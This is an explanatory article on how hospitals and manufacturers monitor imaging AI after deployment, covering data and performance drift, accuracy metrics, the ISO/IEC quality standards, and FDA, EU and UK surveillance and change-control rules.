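# Quality management and performance monitoring of AI software in hospital imaging

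## How an imaging AI runs in a hospital, and what can change after it is installed

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to find abnormalities in medical images, measure organs and lesions, and move urgent examinations to the top of a radiologist's reading list. Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom treat this software as a medical device. Its accuracy can change after installation because hospitals replace scanners, vendors upgrade image processing, patient populations shift and the AI itself is updated. Quality management is the set of documented procedures, responsibilities and records that an organisation uses to control the design, change, supply and follow-up of such a device. Performance monitoring means repeatedly checking, during clinical use, that the software still performs as well as it should.

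The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices containing AI that it has authorised for the American market. On 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) gave the FDA's count as approximately 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. That figure is out of date because the FDA has since updated the list, on 16 June and 4 September according to its device news log, *CDRH New* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the September version, 76 percent of them in radiology.

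### One examination, from the scanner to the report

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) sent pelvic X-rays, such as those taken when a patient comes to the emergency department after a fall, to a model that detects hip fractures. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes this in enough detail to follow one image through the whole process.

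The process starts at the scanner, whose detector and settings determine how bone, soft tissue and noise look in the image. A department may buy a new model, change the radiation dose or adopt a different protocol, and the people who decide this may not know that an AI depends on the images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its own use, also lists new magnetic resonance pulse sequences and new detector technologies among such changes.

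Software on the scanner then turns the raw signal into a picture. It adjusts contrast, sharpness and noise, and in computed tomography (CT) it also reconstructs the slices. An upgrade to this software can change the pixel values, which are all the AI receives, even if a radiologist can read the picture as easily as before. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a mammography upgrade after which an AI flagged three times as many examinations.

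The image leaves the scanner in a standard format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). Its header holds the scanner model, software version, acquisition settings and short text labels such as the study description. Staff choose these labels and sometimes change them. The labels matter because a single CT study may contain localisers, axial slices, reformatted views and several reconstructions, and the AI may need only one of them. According to *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization*, the header fields are frequently incomplete and ambiguous. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, reports the same problem with study and series names. The societies prefer a separate AI that recognises the body part and any contrast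 agent from the image itself. This is more reliable, but it gives the hospital another piece of software to monitor.

A router compares the header with a routing rule. UCSF's rule for the hip model had three conditions: the file had to be a computed radiography image, the study description had to be "PELVIS", and the station name had to belong to a set of pilot scanners. Images from a replacement scanner with a new station name would fail the third condition until someone edited the rule. They would still reach the archive, so nobody would see a fault. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes a different system, in which the hospital information system sends a message when the examination ends and the AI platform then queries the archive for the images. A change to those messages or to the archive could also stop that system without anyone noticing.

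Once the image arrives, a chain of small programs selects the relevant picture, normalises its brightness, crops or resamples it, runs the model and exports the result. At UCSF this took 20 seconds on average. The model located each hip and classified it as fractured, not fractured or containing surgical hardware, with a confidence score. The preparatory steps can also fail on unfamiliar input. The UCSF engineers had to modify one program so that a series with unexpected header attributes would not stop it from converting the rest of the examination.

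Many products turn the score into a decision with an operating threshold, the score above which the AI flags the examination. A lower threshold detects more disease but also causes more false alarms. The threshold stays at the value the manufacturer or hospital set, so if a processing upgrade raises scores, more examinations exceed it and the flag rate (the share of examinations the AI flags) rises. Breast screening programmes call this share the recall rate, which is unrelated to product recalls.

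The result then goes to the image archive, usually called PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where the radiologist views it. In a typical arrangement, described in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, the AI server adds image overlays to the study in the archive, while the measurements go to the reporting software and enter the report through a dictation macro. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that not every archive viewer supports the standard formats for AI results. If a hospital changes its viewer, radiologists can therefore lose access to the AI output even though it is still correct.

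Finally, the way radiologists and other staff use the software can change, as new staff arrive with different habits and people learn to rely on it. At Mayo, one new user repeatedly accepted or rejected body-composition results when they meant to respond to a kidney-stone algorithm, and the team noticed only because the weekly count of interactions jumped. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a more serious, hypothetical case in which a child with bleeding inside the skull has a CT scan at a hospital whose triage AI covers only adults. The radiographer sees the abnormality but does not raise it, assuming that the AI will, and the report comes several hours late.

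### Counting right and wrong answers

A hospital judges the AI's flags by comparing them with a reference standard, which is the best available answer, such as pathology, follow-up or expert review. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 chest X-rays and an AI that flags pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
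|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| AI does not flag | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the AI flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95 percent. Both are calculated from a column of the table, while the predictive values are calculated from a row. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67 percent, and is what a radiologist needs to know when looking at a flagged examination. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged examinations that are correctly unflagged, here 855 of 865, or 98.8 percent.

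The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) describes the AI's scores before any threshold is applied. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. If the AI in the table produced only two scores, high and low, the diseased patient would score higher in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of such pairs and tie in 14 percent, for an AUC of 0.925. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

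AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so an important failure can leave it unchanged. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but the software flags more cases at a fixed threshold.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's scores and the real frequency of disease. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the patients with a score of 0.8 have the disease. Calibration can deteriorate while the model still ranks patients as well as before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury that found this pattern. A department that tracked only AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the problem. Those were not imaging models, but calibration and AUC are calculated the same way for imaging.

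### Four kinds of change

Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of an AI's inputs. Performance drift is a change over time in how well the AI does its task. Data drift may or may not cause performance drift, and a hospital that treats them as the same thing will either investigate harmless changes or miss harmful ones. The causes of drift fall into four groups, and each calls for a different response.

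Acquisition shift is data drift that comes from scanners, imaging protocols or image processing. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) expresses it as a change in the function x = f(z), where z is the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and x is the image. When f changes, the same lung produces a different image. A software upgrade can alter every image from a scanner overnight, so hospital imaging does not fit very well into the scheme of Guan and colleagues, who class distribution shifts as "soft" failures that develop gradually, unlike the sudden "hard" failures that a single corrupt or bizarre image can cause.

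The patients may change instead. A model developed on elderly patients may meet younger ones, or a new referral pathway may alter the share who have the disease, which is called prevalence shift. Return to the table and let prevalence fall from 10 percent to 2 percent. Of 1,000 patients, 20 now have a pneumothorax and the AI flags 18 of them; of the 980 others it flags 49. Sensitivity is still 90 percent (18 of 20) and specificity still 95 percent (931 of 980). But only 18 of the 67 flags are right, so the positive predictive value has dropped from 67 percent to 27 percent. The general formula is:

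PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Calibration also gets worse. If the AI gave every flagged examination a score of 0.67, that score would match the actual risk in the first population but would be about two and a half times the actual risk in the second.

The calculation assumes that only the proportions of diseased and healthy patients change, and that each group looks the same as before. Guan and colleagues use this strict definition of prevalence shift, which they call label shift. Real referral changes rarely fit it. A clinic that begins to see patients earlier may get smaller pneumothoraces as well as fewer of them, and then sensitivity can fall too. Even a change in prevalence alone has practical consequences. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of AI that detects early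 cancerous change in the oesophagus, lists three points at which a developer must deal with prevalence: recalibrating the scores, choosing the decision rule and assessing performance.

Prevalence shift and acquisition shift are also easy to confuse. In the example, the flag rate fell from 13.5 percent to 6.7 percent with no fault in the AI or the scanner. A new detector that lowered the scores could produce the same fall, but the AI would then be missing disease. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method that classifies a detected shift as prevalence, covariate (here, a change in image characteristics) or mixed. The distinction matters because corrections that work for acquisition shift fail when prevalence has changed.

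Concept drift is a change in the relation between the image and the correct answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of updated clinical guidelines that assign a different label to a patient with the same features. A new disease can also cause concept drift, because a shadow on a chest X-ray that once suggested one diagnosis may now suggest another. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* classifies a pandemic as population change, but it usually involves both population change and concept drift. When concept drift occurs alone, the images do not change, so comparing old and new images cannot reveal it. Detecting it requires checking the AI's answers against a current reference standard.

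In a pipeline failure, the images never reach the AI, or the AI produces no output. Mayo's algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week, and Cook and colleagues saw weekly runs of two of them drop to zero. One, which maps nerve fibre tracts in the brain, stopped because staff had changed a series description and the routing rule no longer matched. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped after changes to the technical architecture. A third algorithm, for arteries of the neck and brain, failed more and more often through 2024 as new photon-counting CT scanners came into use. These scanners often produced images too large and slices too thin for the software, which sometimes ran for over an hour before failing. Specialists then had to outline the arteries from scratch, and their median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44.

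Accuracy figures do not show this kind of failure. If 20 of the 100 pneumothorax X-rays in the table never reached the AI, and it flagged 72 of the remaining 80, an audit of its outputs would still report 90 percent sensitivity. But the department would have received flags for only 72 of its 100 pneumothorax patients.

### A fixed model in changing surroundings

Most of these changes matter more because most authorised imaging AI does not adapt to them. Its parameters stay fixed between releases, so it does not learn from the hospital's images. Regulation is a large part of the reason. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wants to alter it generally needs a new submission. Since 2022 the law has allowed an exception for changes that the agency authorises in advance through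 a predetermined change control plan.

Updates that reach the market seldom involve retraining on new data. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) examined 101 updated devices and found that manufacturers reported such retraining for only six. Most of the updates added functions or marketing claims. The count includes only retraining that manufacturers chose to report and predates the FDA's August 2025 guidance on change control plans for AI, so retraining may be more common now. Retraining also involves trade-offs. In the same study, retraining pneumothorax models on data from other hospitals made them more accurate at those hospitals but less accurate at the hospitals where they were first trained.

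A fixed model normally returns the same score for the same pixels, even years later. If its performance drifts between releases, the cause is therefore a change in the images, the patients, the meaning of the diagnosis or its connections to other systems. The hospital controls or observes most of these, but the manufacturer often cannot see them. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, manufacturers in the United Kingdom have a legal duty of post-market surveillance, and hospitals are responsible for clinical governance and post-deployment monitoring. Post-market surveillance means collecting information about a device in use and acting on it. Post-deployment monitoring means the hospital's own checks on the AI and its surroundings after installation.

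## What the manufacturer's quality system must contain

An imaging AI manufacturer learns of changes at hospitals mainly through complaints, service calls and its own surveillance. The procedures in its quality management system (QMS) determine what its staff do with that information. Few hospitals will audit a manufacturer, but a hospital that knows which records the manufacturer must keep can ask about them before buying and can later tell whether the manufacturer investigated its complaint or only filed it.

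Four international standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe most of those records. A manufacturer must follow these standards only where a law or contract requires it.

### From design to release

ISO 13485, now in its third edition (March 2016), covers the QMS as a whole. Its design rules require the manufacturer to specify what the product must do, build it, check the result against that specification (verification) and show that the finished product works for its intended users (validation). For software that detects pneumothorax, one requirement might be a sensitivity of at least 90 percent on chest X-rays from a named list of X-ray detectors. That list matters to a hospital because the manufacturer has no evidence for X-ray detectors outside it. When the manufacturer later changes the design,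 it must first assess how the change affects performance, safety and intended use, then repeat verification and validation as needed.

The same standard covers suppliers, from which an imaging AI company may buy cloud hosting, image annotation or even a complete model. The company must choose suppliers against set criteria, monitor them and, where applicable, obtain their written agreement to notify it of changes before making them. The scanner's manufacturer is usually not one of these suppliers, so it has no duty under such an agreement to warn the AI company about upgrades to the scanner's image processing.

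Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer must also follow the parts of ISO 13485 on complaint handling, data analysis, and corrective and preventive action (CAPA). A complaint is any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a released device is deficient, including a radiologist's remark to a service engineer. The manufacturer must investigate each complaint or record why it did not. Staff then analyse complaints together with service reports, audit results and supplier data to find patterns that no single complaint reveals. Through CAPA, the manufacturer finds the cause of a problem, removes it and checks that the remedy worked. For example, repairing a software fault that lost a result is a corrective action, whereas resending the result is only a correction.

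IEC 62304 covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains the software itself. The first edition dates from 2006 and the IEC amended it in 2015. A second edition has been in preparation, so a hospital should ask which one a manufacturer's documents cite. The amended text sorts software into three safety classes by the harm it could contribute to, after taking account of safeguards outside the software:

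| Class | What could happen despite the outside safeguards |
|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk |
| B | An unacceptable risk of injury that is not serious |
| C | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

The class determines how much of the design and testing the manufacturer must document. Only class C requires a detailed design for every unit of code. Clinical procedures can count as an outside safeguard, so the maker of a triage AI may argue that a missed flag does little harm because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. That argument fails if staff rely on the AI to alert them to urgent cases, as in the Royal College of Radiologists' example of the child with a brain bleed.

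IEC 62304 also requires a maintenance plan, which sets out how the manufacturer will receive and assess feedback after release. It requires configuration management too, which means identifying every version of every component. Good configuration records let an engineer rebuild exactly what ran in a given hospital on a given day. To do this for an AI product, the engineer needs the model's parameters, the operating threshold and the code that prepares the image. The standard predates modern imaging AI and mentions none of these by name, so the manufacturer has to decide to put them under version control. Problem resolution starts with a report. Staff investigate the cause, assess whether it affects safety, tell the people who need to know, and either request a change or record why they will not make one.

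ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019) covers risk management and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, compares it with the manufacturer's own criteria, reduces it where necessary and keeps the analysis in a risk management file.

A common way to estimate the probability of harm is to multiply the chance that a dangerous situation arises by the chance that it then hurts someone. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, the AI missed 10 of 100 pneumothoraces, so a miss occurred in 1 percent of examinations. If the delay after a miss harmed one patient in 50, the probability of harm would be 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000 examinations. If a new X-ray detector then lowered the AI's sensitivity from 90 to 70 percent, the AI would miss 30 pneumothoraces and the probability of harm would triple to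 6 in 10,000. The estimate in the file would then be too low, even though the software had not changed.

ISO 14971 extends risk management beyond release. The manufacturer must collect information from users, installers, its supply chain and published sources, and assess whether it reveals a new hazard or shows that an accepted risk is no longer acceptable. If so, the manufacturer must revise the risk management file and consider action on devices already in use.

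IEC 82304-1, first published in 2016, covers health software sold as a standalone product, without dedicated hardware. It addresses validation and release of the finished product, which IEC 62304 does not cover. The manufacturer must plan and carry out the validation, repeat it after changes, and keep users informed. It must also supply instructions for use and a technical description of the computers, network and inputs the software needs. Of the documents in this section, a hospital will receive only the instructions and technical description.

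### The American regulation since February 2026

ISO 13485 became part of US law on 2 February 2026, when the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) took effect and replaced requirements that dated from 1996. The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that the agency made the change mainly by incorporating the 2016 edition of the standard by reference, to bring its requirements into line with those of other regulators. If ISO publishes a new edition, the 2016 edition will still apply in the United States until the FDA amends the regulation.

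The eCFR, the federal government's continuously updated online code, contains the full text of the *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024). The design rules of ISO 13485 apply to every device in the middle and highest American risk classes, and to devices in the lowest class that are automated with computer software. They therefore cover imaging AI even in the lowest class. If a manufacturer fails to comply, its device is legally "adulterated", and both the device and the people responsible are subject to enforcement.

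The FDA also added its own requirements. When a complaint needs investigation, the manufacturer must record the device's name and identifiers, the date it received the complaint, the complainant's name and contact details, the nature of the complaint, any correction or corrective action, and any reply. Service records must include the date, the work done, who did it and any test data. Further provisions cover unique device identifiers, labelling, and the link between complaints and mandatory reports to the FDA. American law prevails if it conflicts with ISO 13485.

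FDA inspectors can now read a manufacturer's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. The old regulation exempted these from routine inspection, partly so that companies would write them candidly. The questions and answers in the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* confirm that this exemption has gone, and that investigators may read QMS records that predate February 2026. The agency reasons that manufacturers already show these documents to other regulators. NSF's *FDA QMSR* (2026), a guide from a testing and certification organisation, advises companies to write such reports knowing that they could become evidence, which could make the reports more careful or less frank. Inspectors can now use these records to check whether senior managers knew of a cluster of missed findings and what they decided.

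Manufacturers often show hospitals an ISO 13485 certificate as proof of quality. The certificate shows that an outside auditor found that the company's quality system conforms to the standard. The FDA states that it neither requires nor issues these certificates, and that holding one does not exempt a company from inspection. Certification auditors check conformity with the standard every year on a three-year plan, while FDA investigators check compliance with the regulation, including the American additions to the standard, at intervals that depend on risk. The certificate covers the company's procedures and includes no measure of how well a particular AI reads images from a particular scanner.

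### Surveillance law in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) makes post-market surveillance part of the quality management system. The manufacturer must actively gather data on quality, performance and safety throughout a device's life, following a written plan. Software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, the second lowest of the four MDR risk classes. The manufacturer must also write a periodic safety update report, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for higher classes. The report goes to regulators and the notified body, the independent organisation that certifies the device. Hospitals have no general right to see the report, but they can ask for it.

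Hospitals supply much of the data. DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, which covers a session at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, quotes the consultant Hugh Harvey as saying that a manufacturer risks losing its CE mark if it cannot show continued performance, and that it needs feedback from clinical users to do so. At the same session, Sarah Katharina Herber of the University Medical Center Mainz presented a test of three commercial lung-nodule tools on 152 patients with nodules confirmed by biopsy or surgery. The tools generally found the nodules, but their malignancy assessments varied widely, and in some subgroups the false-negative rate reached 70 to 100 percent. These percentages are weak estimates because the subgroups were small, but they are still a good reason to collect data after approval.

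The EU's AI Act will add a second set of duties for providers of high-risk AI, which normally includes any AI medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. Article 17 requires providers to run a QMS that covers, among other things, how they collect, label and store data, which ISO 13485 does not cover in that detail. Article 72 requires a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the AI's performance throughout its life.

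The dates changed in 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission had proposed to move medical devices out of most of the Act. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and the Parliament decided against this on 7 May 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, kept medical devices within the Act but postponed the requirements. These are the dates that matter for imaging AI:

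| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on fitting the Act's requirements into an existing QMS |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules on where equivalent product law can replace parts of the Act |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a template for the monitoring plan |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 17 and the other high-risk requirements begin to apply to medical devices |
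| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk AI intended for use by public authorities, even if its design has not changed |

The monitoring duty in Article 72 should apply to medical devices from August 2028, although the general start date for that part of the Act was 2 August 2026. The duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a medical device high-risk does not apply until the later date. The Commission can relax Article 17 where the MDR already gives equivalent protection, but it has no such power over Article 72.

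If the first unit of a model lawfully reaches the EU market before 2 August 2028, the manufacturer can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could give manufacturers a reason to postpone a major retraining that hospitals would welcome. The 2030 deadline limits the delay for public authorities, which could include publicly run hospitals.

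The MDR may also change. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's committee kept most of the Commission's reform proposal. A progress report by the Council of the EU had put the Parliament's vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that it would be in December. The vote settles only the Parliament's position, and the existing surveillance duties stay in force until the Parliament and the Council adopt a final text.

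### Surveillance law in Great Britain

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024, in force since 16 June 2025, require manufacturers to have a surveillance system and a plan, and to produce regular reports. They cover products sold in Great Britain with either the CE mark or the British UKCA mark. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

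Britain's duties resemble those in the MDR, but it still classifies software under older rules, which put some diagnostic software in class I, the lowest. The manufacturer of class I software writes a simpler surveillance report instead of a periodic safety update report. The same AI can therefore come with different surveillance documents in London and Dublin, so a British hospital should ask for the product's British class and not rely on the European one.

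### What the FDA's draft asks manufacturers to monitor

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is the most specific official text on monitoring AI. It recommends that a monitoring plan describe how the manufacturer will collect and analyse data to detect changes in performance, and how it will watch for their causes: changes in patients or disease prevalence, shifts in the input data, corruption in the data pipeline such as missing or duplicate records, and changes in who uses the device and how. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer will deliver updates and corrective actions in good time and tell users the monitoring results.

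The draft also affects the product's documentation. If safe use depends on monitoring by the hospital, the instructions should describe the methods or tools for it. If the hospital can adjust the operating threshold, the instructions should explain when a different setting is appropriate and how users can see which setting is active. Performance figures should include confidence intervals and, in general, separate results for different data collection equipment.

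But much of this is optional. Most imaging AI reaches the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For these devices, the FDA generally does not assess the QMS during review, and it generally does not require a monitoring plan in the application unless the rules for that type of device require one. It can require a plan more readily for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices. The FDA may therefore not have read a monitoring plan for the AI a hospital is buying, and a detailed plan may not exist.

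The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. It had been on the second-priority list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The draft will need revision because it cites sections of the quality regulation that were removed in February 2026. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not binding requirements.

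### No fixed measure of drift

None of the four standards specifies a measure of drift or an alarm threshold. They apply to many kinds of medical device or health software, and ISO 14971 expressly leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the manufacturer. Articles 17 and 72 of the AI Act and the FDA draft do not set an alarm threshold either. The MDR comes closest, because its Annex III requires the surveillance plan to include suitable indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks, but the manufacturer chooses both.

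A single legal limit would not suit every setting. If the flag rate doubles in breast screening, many more women are called back for tests, while the same change in a small emergency department may be due to chance. Without a single limit, however, two manufacturers of similar products can set very different limits and both comply, and neither has to publish them. A hospital can ask each manufacturer which indicators it tracks, what value triggers an investigation, how many hospitals contribute data and how often anyone looks at the results. A manufacturer selling in the EU should be able to answer from its surveillance plan.

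### One complaint, record by record

Suppose a hospital installs new X-ray detectors in its emergency department. Over the next month, radiologists find 20 pneumothoraces, 6 of which the AI missed. The manufacturer's evidence suggested that it would miss about 2. The lead radiologist emails the manufacturer with the examination dates, the AI version and the detector model. The table shows what should happen next. The numbers are invented, but the records are required.

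| What the manufacturer's staff do | Record they create or update | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Log the email as a complaint | Complaint record | ISO 13485, clause 8.2.2; in the US also section 820.35 |
| Decide whether to notify a regulator | Reporting decision, with reasons | ISO 13485, clause 8.2.3, and national law |
| Rerun the images on the same software version | Problem report, linked to the configuration record | IEC 62304, clauses 8 and 9 |
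| Compare the missed cases with the estimated risk | Risk management file | ISO 14971, clause 10 |
| Look for the same pattern at other hospitals | Trend analysis | ISO 13485, clause 8.4 |
| Find the cause and plan a remedy | CAPA file | ISO 13485, clause 8.5 |
| Change the software or the list of supported detectors | Change request, design change record and test results | ISO 13485, clause 7.3.9; IEC 62304, clauses 6 and 8 |
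| Answer the hospital and warn others with the same detector | Reply in the complaint record; advisory notice | ISO 13485, clauses 7.2.3 and 8.3.3 |
| Report the outcome to senior management | Management review | ISO 13485, clause 5.6 |

The rerun works only if the hospital can supply the images as the AI received them, with patient identities removed. Because the model is fixed, the engineers should be able to reproduce each miss. If they cannot, the images or the version probably differ from those in the complaint. Once they reproduce the misses, they may find that the scores on the new detector's images cluster just below the threshold, which would suggest acquisition shift.

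The trend analysis matters because one hospital's results can look bad by chance. If the true miss rate is still 10 percent, the probability of 6 or more misses among 20 patients is about 1.1 percent. If 200 hospitals each had 20 such patients in a month, about two of them would see a result this bad by chance. Considered alone, either result would look like strong evidence of a fault, and those two hospitals are the most likely to complain. The manufacturer therefore needs to know whether the other hospitals with the new detector also have more misses than usual, which would make chance an implausible explanation.

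A manufacturer can still stop investigating too early. Under the American rule, it need not repeat an investigation it has already carried out for a similar complaint, as long as it records the reason for not repeating it. This is reasonable for a known software fault but risky for missed findings, because similar complaints can have different causes. The software may miss one pneumothorax because it is subtle and another because the image came from a new detector. A hospital told that a miss is a "known limitation" should ask which earlier investigation the manufacturer relied on and whether it covered the same detector.

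Even if the manufacturer concludes that the problem was caused by the detector's image processing and not by its own product, ISO 13485 requires it to exchange relevant information with the outside party whose activities contributed to the complaint. Here, that is the detector's maker, the hospital or both.

Before closing the CAPA file, the manufacturer has to check, again with the hospital's help, that the remedy worked. A note that the update was installed is not evidence of this. Suppose the software misses no more than 2 of the next 20 pneumothoraces after an update. If the miss rate were still 30 percent, a result that good would occur only about 4 percent of the time, so it is fair evidence of an improvement.

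### When a hospital builds its own AI

When a hospital writes its own software, as the Mayo Clinic did with its 17 algorithms, no outside manufacturer runs a complaint system or keeps a risk file. Whether the law requires the hospital to do these things depends on where it is and who uses the software.

American law defines a manufacturer broadly, as anyone who designs, assembles or processes a finished device. The eCFR text includes those who only develop the specification, so a hospital that hires a software company to write the code may still count as a manufacturer. But the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* describes the regulation as applying to manufacturers who intend to distribute devices commercially. A separate rule exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA if they make devices solely for their own practice. That exemption was not written for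 large hospital networks, and it is uncertain how far it protects them. If the hospital sells or licenses the AI to others, it is much clearer that it takes on the manufacturer's duties, because it is then distributing a device.

A hospital can also acquire duties by altering a product it bought. The American regulation covers "remanufacturers", who significantly change a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. Choosing a threshold setting that the instructions permit should not count as remanufacturing. Retraining the model on local images could count, as could modifying an adult product's software so that it can be used on children.

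In the EU, Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts health institutions from most manufacturer duties for devices they make and use themselves, if they meet certain conditions. The hospital must meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements, work under an appropriate QMS and document the device's design and performance. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance, publish a declaration, review experience from clinical use and take any corrective action needed. It may not make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity, so giving the software to a neighbouring hospital under separate ownership would end the exemption, even if no money changed hands. The arrival of an equivalent commercial product might also end it, so the hospital has to keep checking the market.

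Great Britain regulates in-house devices more lightly. Its device regulations generally do not cover software that a hospital makes and uses on its own patients within one legal entity, because the hospital has not placed it on the market. In England, a separate NHS standard for clinical risk management, DCB0129, still applies to organisations that make health software, including NHS bodies that write their own. A British hospital trust that supplies its AI to another trust should expect to need the British or European conformity mark and the surveillance system required of a commercial manufacturer.

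## Controlling changes to the AI software

When a manufacturer changes a product that hospitals already use, its own staff are the first to decide whether a regulator must review the new version. They record the decision in the company's quality system, where an inspector may not read it for years, if at all. A hospital therefore cannot assume that anyone outside the company has examined the version it is about to install.

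### The American test

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer of a device cleared through the 510(k) route must file a new submission if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies this test to changes that improve safety or effectiveness as well as those that reduce it. Good test results do not remove the duty to file once the risk assessment has found that the change could have a significant effect.

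The guidance sets out a series of questions for deciding whether a software change needs a new submission. Staff first check whether the change only strengthens cybersecurity, and then whether it only returns the software to the specification of the last cleared version. In either case a new submission is unlikely to be necessary, though the manufacturer must still check for side effects and document the change. For any other change, staff check whether it introduces a new or altered risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control, whether it requires a new or altered safeguard to prevent such harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications tied to the intended use. A yes to any of these three questions makes a new submission likely.

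The final question usually determines whether retraining requires a submission, because retraining is normally meant to change accuracy. If the manufacturer intends a significant improvement, the FDA considers a submission likely to be required for that reason alone. If a manufacturer advertises much better detection in its release notes but mentions neither a new clearance nor a change control plan, the hospital should ask how the manufacturer decided whether a submission was required.

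Small changes can also add up, so the manufacturer must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared rather than with its own previous release. If four updates each lower the specificity of the pneumothorax AI by one percentage point, specificity falls from 95 to 91 percent. Each update looks minor, but together they raise the number of false alarms among 900 patients without a pneumothorax from 45 to 81.

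### The European test

In the EU, the test depends on which certificate the product has. Some products are still sold under certificates that predate the MDR. For the classes that include most imaging AI, this can continue until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer makes no significant change to the design or intended purpose. The MDCG, a group of member state representatives, explains what "significant" means for these products in its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), which is not legally binding. If a change is significant, the old certificate does not cover the new version, which needs certification under the MDR.

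According to MDCG, adding an indication, a patient group or a new kind of user is a significant change, while narrowing the intended purpose is not. A corrective action is not significant if the national authority has assessed and accepted it. MDCG provides a separate flowchart for software. The consultancy OpenRegulatory's summary lists a changed algorithm, a modified architecture and a new diagnostic feature among the significant changes. Security updates and corrections of errors that pose no safety risk are not significant.

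It is less clear whether retraining changes the algorithm. A change-evaluation template from OpenRegulatory treats a model update that improved performance as leaving the algorithm unchanged, because the prediction model stayed the same. Under that interpretation, a manufacturer could retrain a model under its old European certificate and still need a new submission in the United States. However, a design change is also significant if it adversely affects safety or performance, and a retrained model can perform worse for some patients even if its average performance improves.

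For products certified under the MDR itself, the manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. Where the notified body has certified the technical documentation of a particular device, which happens mainly in the highest-risk classes, it must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. For most imaging AI, the manufacturer and notified body therefore settle many of the details in an agreement that hospitals do not see.

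Hospitals can see the product's identifier. According to *MDCG 2020-3*, by the certification body SQS, the software flowchart draws on the MDR's rules for unique device identifiers. Under those rules, a change to the software's original performance, safety or interpretation of data requires a new device identifier, whereas a minor revision changes only the production identifier. A new device identifier on an update that the vendor calls "minor" is a good reason to ask for the test results.

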